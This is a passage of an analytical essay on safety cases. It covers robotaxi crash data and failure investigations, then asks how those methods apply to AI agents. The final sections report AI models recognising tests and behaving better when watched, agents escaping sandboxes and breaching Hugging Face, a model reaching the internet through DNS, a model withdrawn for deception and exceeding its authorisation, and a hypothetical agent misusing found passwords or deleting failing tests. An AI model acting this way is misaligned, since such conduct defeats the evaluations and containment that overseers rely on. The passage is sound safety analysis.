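Jang included every American operator by comparing types of crash, which doesn't require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle, whereas the two are equally common for human-driven cars. The pattern was similar without Waymo, though few crashes remained. Because the comparison leaves out mileage, it can't show whether a fleet with this favourable mix still crashes too often.

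Tesla publishes figures on miles between collisions, but mainly for a system that a driver must supervise. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) calls these figures useful early signals that need a fairer comparison before they can support firm conclusions. For Chinese robotaxi fleets, there seems to be no openly documented comparison that combines crashes, mileage and a human benchmark. The American results are not evidence that these fleets are safer or less safe than Waymo's.

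### What an average can hide

Waymo's record is strong evidence that unknown hazardous scenarios have so far caused little harm in its cities, but it does not show which ones remain. If the cars could not detect a person lying in the road, and the fleet encountered one every 50 million miles, the roughly five resulting crashes would lower the reduction in injury crashes only from 82.1% to 81.6%. Koopman, quoted by Infobae, objects that aggregate dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down such edge cases.

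Results can also differ sharply between conditions. Jang cites a study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, who matched crashes of automated and human-driven vehicles by circumstances. Automated vehicles had fewer crashes in most circumstances, but 5.25 times as many at dawn or dusk, which is consistent with a weakness in low sun. However, the data include driver-assistance systems, so the result may not hold for driverless cars.

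Robotaxi passengers also benefit more than people in other vehicles. Crashes that set off the robotaxi's own airbags were 95% less frequent than for human-driven cars. Subtracting these from all airbag crashes leaves those in which airbags deployed only in another vehicle. These occurred about 0.24 times per million miles, compared with 0.55 for human-driven cars, a reduction of a little over half.

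Waymo's cars have 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes per mile than the human benchmark, although such crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and only a sixth of the benchmark's. IIHS estimated that other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven ones, with an interval from 65% less often to 3% more often. It is therefore unlikely that cautious robotaxis shift a large amount of risk onto the drivers behind them by braking unexpectedly.

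Early evidence on crashes with cyclists was less clear. IIHS found a rate 19% higher than for human drivers, but this was based on only three crashes, with an interval from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's larger record includes nine injury crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65.

Even at this mileage, an increased risk to a smaller group can go unnoticed. Human drivers would have had about 93 injury crashes with pedestrians in Waymo's 271 million miles, and Waymo had seven. If wheelchair users were involved in 1% of the human crashes, that would be about one of the 93. If robotaxis tripled the risk to them, three of Waymo's seven crashes would involve a wheelchair user, and the reduction for pedestrians as a whole would still be 93%. Someone would have to read the seven reports to notice the increase, and the federal form has no field for wheelchairs.

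## Failures on the road and what the assurance missed

Unlike crash rates, reports on single failures describe second by second what a car's sensors detected and how its software responded. Readers can also use them to ask which kind of evidence would have revealed the problem earlier.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk at that point. The operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was looking down towards her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

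The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar detected the woman nearly 110 metres away, 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next four seconds the software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object, a vehicle again and then a bicycle, with several changes back and forth, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it treated her either as stationary or as traffic moving along the next lane.

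Under the software's braking limits, the car needed about 41 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about two seconds before impact. The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back the brakes for one second, a delay Uber had built in because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. By the end of the delay, a collision was unavoidable. Uber had designed the software to respond to that situation by slowing the car gradually and sounding an alert, rather than braking fully to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

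The pause made little difference here, although it looks like the worst of these choices. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so without the pause the car would have slowed by only about 8 mph and hit her at roughly 35 mph. Losing her track contributed much more to the crash.

The software made almost no allowance for jaywalking. It assumed no destination for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could still predict a crossing from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. People cross roads like this every day, so the scenario was foreseeable. A track test with a dummy and a bicycle could have revealed the weakness. Counting how often the software changed its classification of the same object in recordings of earlier drives could also have revealed it, without putting anyone at risk. The system reported no sensor or system failure during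 the trip, so the weakness was a functional insufficiency.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and attributed several contributing causes to Uber's inadequate safety culture. According to Fortune (2019), Uber's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan and had cut its crews from two operators to one less than five months before the crash. Uber afterwards changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake hard even when this can only make a crash less severe. It also stopped disabling Volvo's built-in emergency braking. Uber told investigators that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is weak evidence of how the software would respond to other pedestrians, because the engineers already knew this pedestrian's path when they made the changes.

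### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody aboard and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. On the far side of the junction, a pedestrian was crossing against the signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

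*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Koopman recommends assuming that the report is as favourable to Cruise as possible.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The pedestrian crosses the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi speeds up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because a learned component predicts that she will be out of the way in time |
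| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but the software does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph, in view of the robotaxi's camera |
| −2.0 | The software stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane 21.5 feet ahead. Braking at this moment would have avoided contact |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
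| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software wrongly registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with her underneath |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, after its wheels slipped and the software cut the manoeuvre short |

Cruise had designed the car to pull over after a collision to avoid blocking traffic. Without the wheel slip, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving and did not wait for them. The technical part of the commissioned report identified no hardware or software failure, which makes this another case of functional insufficiency.

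Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact, and their discussions included the phrase "insane hypothetical". They have a point about the exact sequence of events, which probably wasn't in any scenario catalogue. The dragging is harder to excuse, because an engineer using STPA would ask when the command to pull over is hazardous, and "when someone is under the car" is an obvious answer. A test with a dummy on a track could then have shown whether the car detected a person underneath it. A simulation that records only whether a crash occurs would have ended before the dragging began.

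*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests, as a simple precaution, that a car that has crashed with a pedestrian should wait for a remote operator's confirmation before moving. This would have worked in the Cruise crash even though the software had lost track of the pedestrian, because the car had stopped for an object it assumed might be a person.

In-service reporting depends on companies disclosing what they know, and Cruise's first two mandatory reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. More than 100 people at the company, including the chief executive, knew about it by the time Cruise was discussing the crash with regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says it learned of the dragging from another agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November. Koopman argues that the failure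 to disclose the dragging, more than the crash itself, eventually shut down the service.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced this to two features that were each reasonable alone. The software had long been programmed to avoid obstructing "priority vehicles", which include buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how it predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was obstructing the bus and move off.

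The scenario is very familiar. If every release had been tested on whether the car waits until the bus turns off its lights, the test could have revealed the fault, provided the simulated bus triggered the same prediction. Analysts who examined only the new prediction method would probably have missed the hazard, because it came from how an older feature used the predictions.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. In October, its engineers noticed that cases were becoming more frequent and found the cause. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. No car hit anyone. NHTSA had opened its own investigation on 17 October, prompted by media reports (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025)).

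The update did not end the violations. On 1 December a Waymo car in Austin passed a bus that was loading students and had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute, according to the school district's police chief in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. The chief said Waymo had refused repeated requests to suspend its service, while Waymo claimed its cars were now better around school buses than human drivers. The August release may not explain all the earlier cases, because the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counts six in that city since May.

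A later case had a different cause, a wrong answer from remote assistance. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this account as preliminary. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so the car did no worse than the traffic around it, but a correct answer would have kept it stopped. Testing the driving software alone could not have revealed this problem. Waymo would have had to measure how often its remote staff answer such questions wrongly and how often the car relies on their answers.

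### Dark junctions and closed freeways

Waymo's robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* Dead traffic lights are foreseeable, and UL's example of a burning building already includes them. Cruise cars had also blocked streets in the city in 2023.

A test with one car at one dark junction might not reveal this problem, because a single stopped car is a small obstruction, while a power failure affects every car in the area at once. If 300 cars each need a minute of help from remote staff and 20 people are on duty, the last car waits 15 minutes, even if every answer is correct. Developers can find such bottlenecks by simulating the whole fleet and its remote staff together. The European Commission's October 2026 proposal for a recovery plan addresses such failures.

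NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events, on only three days, in which Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to make its cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Seven cars failing in one day breaks the failure-free formula's assumption that miles are independent.

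Waymo paused its freeway service, decided on a recall in June and updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight and slow down near them. It began to return to freeways on 25 June. In the autumn, three of its cars entered an active construction zone near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on a freeway. On 11 November the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them from all California freeways (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

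Closed roads could not have surprised anyone at Waymo. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) describes six Waymo cars stuck on a coned-off road at a freeway ramp two years earlier. One had pulled over behind the cones, and the others followed it, along with some human drivers.

### Sorting the failures

Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in anyway. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that the water swept the car away, and that another Waymo car had to be pulled out of high water in the same city 16 days earlier.

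The other recall followed a collision at a junction where police were directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the car obeyed an officer's directions until something hid the officer from view. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less reliable source, adds that the officer had signalled the car to stop, and that it moved off once passing traffic hid him.

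| Kind of failure | Cases | Evidence that could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown scenario | Cruise's first impact | Counting how often the software loses track of people nearby |
| Known scenario, badly handled | Tempe; school buses after the August release; flooded road; police officer; freeway closures | Track tests and simulation, repeated for each release |
| Failure after the first collision | Cruise's dragging | Design analysis of what the car does after an impact; track tests with a dummy under the car |
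| Many vehicles failing at once | Power failure; freeway closures | Simulation of the whole fleet and its remote staff |
| Failure of the organisation | Uber's supervision of its operators; Cruise's disclosure; perhaps the wrong answer about the school bus | Audits of safety management |

Some causes recur across companies, such as software losing track of what it has already detected. In Tempe, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions. Cruise's software lost track of a pedestrian whom another car had just hit a few feet away, and Waymo's apparently stopped acting on an officer's signal when the officer was out of sight. A test of single images cannot reveal this weakness, because it depends on what the software retains from one moment to the next.

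In four cases, a feature meant to prevent one problem caused another. Uber's pause was meant to prevent needless braking, and Cruise's pull-over was meant to keep the road clear. Waymo's cars passed school buses so as not to obstruct them, and entered construction zones partly to avoid other hazards. Engineers who analyze hazards one at a time can approve each of these features, so they also need to ask when each protective feature would be the wrong response.

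### How many of the scenarios were unknown?

Of the nine road failures described here, only Cruise's first impact involved a situation that a competent team might reasonably have left off its list of scenarios. The one death involved a pedestrian crossing a road. These cases give little support to the assumption, common in work on driverless cars, that the main danger comes from scenarios nobody has thought of.

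One defence of the claim is that the list was too coarse. Waymo's engineers knew about school buses, but presumably not about a car that stops for one and then calculates that it is in the way. At that level of detail, the scenario was unknown and hazardous until September 2025. A pedestrian whose classification changes every few tenths of a second was also an unknown, hazardous scenario. This is a fair reading of ISO 21448, but it changes the remedy less than one might expect. The developer could still have found these cases by varying scenarios it already had, without imagining a new kind of object or event.

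A bigger problem for drawing conclusions is that the sample is unrepresentative. Six of the nine failures are Waymo's, mainly because it drives most of the driverless miles in the United States and American recall reports are public. Outsiders are also more likely to notice failures of a recognized type. The bus in Austin, for example, carried cameras to record vehicles that pass it, and police can issue citations for passing. If a car fails to detect an unusual object but happens not to hit it, there may be no public record. Hindsight also makes scenarios look more foreseeable than they were. The cases show that known scenarios still cause serious failures after years of testing, but not how much risk remains in unknown ones.

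### Recalls as feedback

The freeway recall was the sixth for Waymo's fleet, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, and the company filed two more on 19 November 2026. Waymo's recalls rarely require a garage visit because the company owns the cars and updates them remotely, often before it files the paperwork.

This makes repairs much faster than they are for ordinary cars. Waymo took 56 days from the first known school-bus case to the last update. But the cars covered about 16 million miles in that time, at the 2 million miles a week that NHTSA attributed to the fleet.

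In a recall report, a complete remedy means that every car has the new software, not that the behaviour has stopped. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the school-bus recall because most of the incidents reported to it had happened after the remedy date. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

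Neither fact shows whether the update worked. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update, and NHTSA kept collecting reports afterwards, so most of the incidents could have come after the update even if the rate had fallen sharply. Citations depend on someone recording the car and on police acting on the recording. Violations per encounter with a stopped bus would be a more useful measure. By the failure-free formula, the car would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it now fails at most once in 1,000.

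A fix can also work as intended without stopping a behaviour that has several causes. The November 2025 update corrected the conflict between waiting for a bus and getting out of its way, but two months later a remote agent gave a wrong answer, which the update could not correct. The freeway update may have had the same limitation, since a car can enter a closed lane by missing a sign, misjudging the gaps between cones or following another car.

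Restricting the operational design domain is more dependable than either update, but it reduces service. On the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo began keeping its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It has now halted freeway trips across the United States while it works on the latest recall.

Lifting a restriction requires better evidence than imposing one. Before Waymo's driverless cars return to California's freeways, the DMV wants proof that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to WOKV's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The DMV should test these abilities with closures that Waymo's engineers have not seen, and with several cars arriving one after another.

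## What the driving standards suggest for general learning agents

The DMV can demand such tests because anyone can close a road with cones, and everybody agrees that a car should stay out. A car that stops in front of the cones has usually done no harm, and its software reacts to them the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. A general learning agent, which has no fixed operational design domain, can lack all of these advantages. A chess program has more of them than a coding agent, which writes and runs software for its users, and a coding agent has more than a general-purpose model such as those behind ChatGPT.

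### What each method needs

Design analysis starts from a list of hazardous behaviours. The list is short for a car, which can do little more than steer, brake and accelerate. A coding agent with command-line access can run any program, and whether a command such as deleting 10,000 files does harm depends on what the user wanted. Engineers can still ask STPA's questions about the few actions that reach beyond the agent's workspace, such as sending a message, publishing code or using a password.

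The failure-free formula needs a bounded domain, so that the test resembles later use. Waymo can keep its cars on streets like those where it tested them. But people give a coding agent harder tasks as soon as it improves, so the tasks it has already completed safely are a poor sample of the ones it will get next. The domain therefore shifts with each release, and retraining also changes the agent itself.

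Scenario databases need situations that people can describe with parameters. A cut-in can be described by a gap and two speeds, but an agent's situation includes every text it reads, and a single sentence in a file can change what it does next. Nobody can define a range for all possible sentences and sample from it. Aviation offers a partial solution. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) contrasts the scenario-based domains of self-driving cars with a domain defined by its data, including the categories of data that a learned component can encounter in operation. For an agent, these categories might be text from its user, from the developer and from strangers on the web. They describe the agent's situation only coarsely, but software can check them at every step.

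Ryan and McDermid (2024) point out in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that an operating domain depends on human understanding of variations and expected limitations. But a trained system may respond to differences that no person would think to write down.

Simulation works better for software than for cars. A chess program can be tested on the actual game. A coding agent can run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with the same operating system and tools that customers use, and without the camera models that a driving simulator needs. But the sandbox leaves out live websites, other companies' systems and colleagues who reply to messages.

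Acceptance criteria require agreement on which harms count, and people agree most easily on extreme ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its categories from two laws, using catastrophic risk from California's frontier AI act and systemic risk from the EU AI Act. California's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. An agent that wipes one company's records falls far below that. A driving rule with a similar threshold would cover motorway pile-ups but not a car hitting one cyclist.

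Regulation 185 compares the car with a competent and careful human driver. Police reports and mileage data can be used to estimate at least how often average drivers crash. No comparable record shows how often programmers delete the wrong database, and no human job resembles answering millions of people at once on every subject.

The car also needs somewhere safe to stop. Stopping safely is often easier for software. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Control Room, a central system that authorises research jobs, can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, and that it denies all requests if it breaks down. But it works by cutting off the model's further output, so a script that the agent has already started might keep running. Halting an agent halfway through moving a customer's database could also leave the database unusable.

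Finally, every kind of test works only if the system does not act differently because it is being tested. The driving standards hardly discuss this condition, because cars generally meet it. The table gives a rough judgement of where the conditions hold.

| Condition | Game-playing program | Robot in a fixed workspace | Coding agent | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded domain | Yes, the rules of the game | Mostly | Only if the developer enforces one | No |
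| Describable scenarios | Yes | Mostly: objects, positions, people nearby | Tools and permissions, but not text | No |
| Agreed harm | Hardly any harm to agree on | Yes: injury and damage | Outside its workspace, mostly | Only for extreme harm |
| Human benchmark | Yes, rated players | Partly, from workplace accidents | No usable records | No |
| Safe fallback | Yes | Usually, unless it is carrying something | Usually, unless halfway through a change | It can refuse, which may also do harm |
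| Same behaviour under test | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Probably | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The robot is the most similar to a driverless car, and its developers could use most of the methods with small changes. But some standards exclude AI from high-integrity functions, which must hardly ever fail, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical AI Takes Functional Safety Cues From Automotive*. The drafters of newer standards are looking for a credible way to include AI in a safety case. If a general-purpose model controls the robot, the doubts in the last column also apply to it.

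### Proposals that carry the ideas over

The operational design domain is the most direct borrowing from the driving standards. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written while Khlaaf worked at the security firm Trail of Bits, proposed one for AI. In her summary, Khlaaf writes that without defined operating envelopes, evaluating these models has become "intractable due to the sheer number of applications and risks posed". Her domain sets out the conditions in which a system should behave properly, and developers and auditors assess risks against those conditions. If the same model summarised notes in a hospital and wrote code for a bank, her proposal would require a separate domain and assessment for each use.

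This is sound, but hard to apply to general-purpose models, which customers buy partly because they don't have to declare a purpose. A developer would have to either restrict its product or stop claiming that the model is safe in general. The second option seems more honest. The idea fits best where the law already requires a stated purpose. Stettinger's *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* applies operational design domains and lists of required behaviours to systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, and the Act defines many of these by their use, such as sorting job applications.

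In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues started from the safety case and described four arguments that a developer of advanced AI could make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent it from causing one, that it can be trusted not to cause one even though it could, or that AI advisers people have good reason to trust judge it safe. The first three have counterparts in driving. A parking system that never exceeds walking pace can do only limited damage, a guard layer can stop a car whose planner fails, and validation is meant to show that the planner can be trusted. The fourth has no counterpart in the driving standards. The first argument also stops holding for AI models as their abilities grow with each version, whereas the parking system keeps its top speed.

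*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that developers of the most capable systems should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Development includes training and fine-tuning, which is further training for a narrower purpose. A carmaker doesn't need a safety case for this stage because a perception network can't injure anyone while it is being trained in a data centre, but an AI agent can do damage during training if it has access to a computer network.

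*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) aims to rethink the foundations of these arguments. Its definition of a safety case includes safety "in a given context". Aurora can name its context, the route between Dallas and Houston, but a general-purpose model has no obvious equivalent, which raises Khlaaf's problem again.

Koopman has turned to embodied AI, meaning AI in physical machines. His book on the subject uses robotaxis as its example, according to Embedded.fm's *Just Turn Off All the Computers*. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) asks who responds when a system leaves the operating environment named in its safety case, and who prevents deliberate abuse. Human drivers used to do both without a written requirement. A programmer who types each command fills much the same role, but no one fills it when an agent works alone through the night.

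Koopman also wants engineers to make sure that a system meets many safety constraints at once, instead of treating safety as one quantity to optimise, according to the abstract of his talk at the Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo (2026). For example, Waymo's low injury rate does not entitle its cars to pass stopped school buses, and saving 1,000 hours of work would not entitle a coding agent to use a password it found by accident. This idea is easier than most to apply to general agents because it does not require an estimate of total risk. It is harder to apply to harmful content and disinformation, which Koopman discusses alongside physical machines in *Autonomous System Safety*, because people disagree about where to set the constraints.

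### Safety cases before training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI moves the safety case to an earlier stage. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls the full safety case an aspiration and concedes that it is hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because complex behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

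OpenAI's guidelines cover containment, monitoring and alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developers intend. They apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Several senior managers review each safety case, and any one of them can veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

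A carmaker makes a safety case for a finished vehicle on known roads, whereas OpenAI has to make one for a model whose behaviour will change during training. But OpenAI has far more control over the model's environment than a carmaker has over roads and weather, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) now recommends training frontier models without live internet access. As the model moves from research to internal use and then to the public, the safety case relies less on containment and more on the model's alignment and the controls around it. A safety review has to approve each step.

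UL 4600 is voluntary, but Raj reports that Control Room requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Under the September guidelines, however, the reviewers all work for OpenAI. They also have no established technical standard to apply, which puts frontier developers roughly where carmakers were before 2019. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), finds that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and hopes to help develop best practice that could later inform formal standards.

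### When the system recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test, but a language model can recognise a test without being programmed to. It infers its situation from text, and the text of an artificial task often contains clues that it is a test.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding this from the user. They trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against deception before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers edited the reasoning to strengthen that belief, and more common when they edited it to weaken the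 belief. Some of the reduction may therefore come from the models recognising tests more often.

Anthropic reported a related result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same month. When its researchers suppressed internal activity linked to recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. These models are now old, but the problem remains. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI asks developers in its 2026 guidelines to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block a run.

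The effect on the failure-free formula is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent misbehaves in a share p of real tasks, recognises a share s of tests, and always behaves well when it does. Its failure rate in testing is then (1 − s)p. After n tests without a failure, the developer can claim with 95% confidence only that

p ≤ 3 / [n(1 − s)]

If the agent recognises none of the 3,000 tests, the limit is 1 in 1,000. If it recognises 90% of them, the limit is 1 in 100, and at 99% the limit is 1 in 10. An agent that recognises every test could pass any number of them without giving evidence about how it performs on real tasks.

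The developer therefore has to estimate s, mainly from the reasoning the model writes before it acts. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends hiding this reasoning from the automated graders that score the model during training. If graders marked the model down for suspicious reasoning, it might learn to omit that reasoning but act the same way. Even honest reasoning gives only a lower bound on s, since a model may recognise a test without saying so in writing. Evidence from real use avoids much of the problem, as it does for cars, but by then the agent can do real damage.

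### Leaving the test track

The 2026 incidents show a second difference from driving. In July, OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped from their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, a model in training used a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach the live internet, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In both cases, the developer's evidence relied on the system staying in a closed domain, and the system left it.

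Snow can also take a car outside its domain, but the chance of snow does not rise when leaving the domain would help the car. An agent that training has rewarded for finishing tasks, by contrast, may look for a way out of its domain precisely when its task is impossible inside it. OpenAI now uses teams of its strongest models to search for gaps in its containment. This is a sensible use of automated search, though, as usual, a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret.

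OpenAI also reports that its monitoring flagged the September escape within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The company replayed the July recordings through its new monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. The September result is stronger evidence because OpenAI already knew what had happened in July when it ran the replay, just as Uber knew what had happened in Tempe when it calculated how its revised software would have braked there.

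### A coding agent, worked through

Suppose a company sells an agent that fixes bugs in customers' software. Its safety case might contain the following elements.

| Element | Coding agent |
|---|---|
| Declared domain | Fixing reported bugs in a copy of one customer's code, for up to two hours, without internet access or permission to use live systems |
| Hazardous behaviour | Changing or sending anything outside the copy |
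| Functional insufficiency | The agent treats a restriction as one more obstacle to overcome |
| Triggering conditions | The software cannot run without a live database; a settings file contains a password; a file contains hidden instructions |
| Claim | The agent tries to leave its domain in at most 1 in 10,000 tasks |
| Evidence | 30,000 sandbox tasks without an attempt |
| Defeater | The agent may recognise the sandbox and behave better there |
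| Safety performance indicator | Attempts per 10,000 customer tasks, counted by the network and not by the agent |

The developer investigates the defeater by searching the agent's reasoning for mentions that it might be in a test. Suppose such mentions appear in 24,000 of the 30,000 tasks. The other 6,000 support a limit of only 1 in 2,000, and the agent may have recognised some of those as tests without saying so.

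The result depends on the mix of tasks, which is a separate weakness. Suppose that in only 300 of the 30,000 tasks the agent needed a live database and could see a password for it. Those 300 tasks support an upper limit of 1 attempt in 100 for this combination. If the combination also makes up 1% of customers' tasks, it could account for as many as 1 attempt in 10,000 tasks overall, which is the entire allowance. If customers leave more passwords visible and the share is 5%, the limit rises to 1 in 2,000. The developer has to measure this share in real customers' code, which many customers will not want to let anyone inspect.

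It could instead rely on the sandbox as a guard. Suppose 1 attempt in 100 finds a gap. An agent that tries once gets out 1% of the time, but one that tries 100 independent routes gets out 63% of the time, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ is 0.63. A guard that looks adequate in single trials can therefore fail against a persistent agent. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the same problem with a model trained for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities for unwanted actions.

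After release, the developer can use the indicator to test the claim. With 500,000 tasks a month, an agent exactly at the limit would average 50 attempts a month. It would reach 75 in fewer than one month in 1,000, so a count of 75 would be strong evidence that the claim is false. The developer would have this evidence even if every attempt had failed.

But the network can count only the attempts it detects, and an agent that escapes through a DNS misconfiguration may leave no blocked connection. The developer therefore also needs an independent monitor outside the sandbox, with a limit on how long it may take to raise an alert. Neither indicator covers harm inside the domain, such as when the agent deletes a failing test so that the software appears to work. The share of the agent's changes that customers later reverse would be a rough indicator of such harm, although customers may not notice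 it for months.

The largest gap concerns triggers missing from the list. During limited internal use, OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways that existing evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access while it built new evaluations. Under ISO 21448, developers look for missing triggers by testing cars on real roads with safety drivers. A person can supervise one car but may struggle to follow an agent that issues hundreds of commands an hour, so the coding agent's developer would have to show how often its human reviewers catch an attempt.

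### Discipline or false assurance

Supporters of AI safety cases can point out that such gaps become visible only when somebody writes the argument down. A written claim also lets outsiders hold the developer to it. Trail of Bits' *NTIA Comments*, sent to an American government agency, argue that without legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds, accountability practices are effective only to the extent that they assess claims the developer has already specified.

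OpenAI has started to let outsiders do this. Apollo will spend four months with a team of six assessing four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests and see safety case documents, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This goes further than the published audit of Waymo's safety case programme.

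In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its authorisation. OpenAI mentions this decision alongside its new safety cases, but its head of safety systems, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, attributes it to poor results on alignment tests. A company can act on such results without a safety case, so the cancellation is better evidence for the value of testing than for the value of structured argument.

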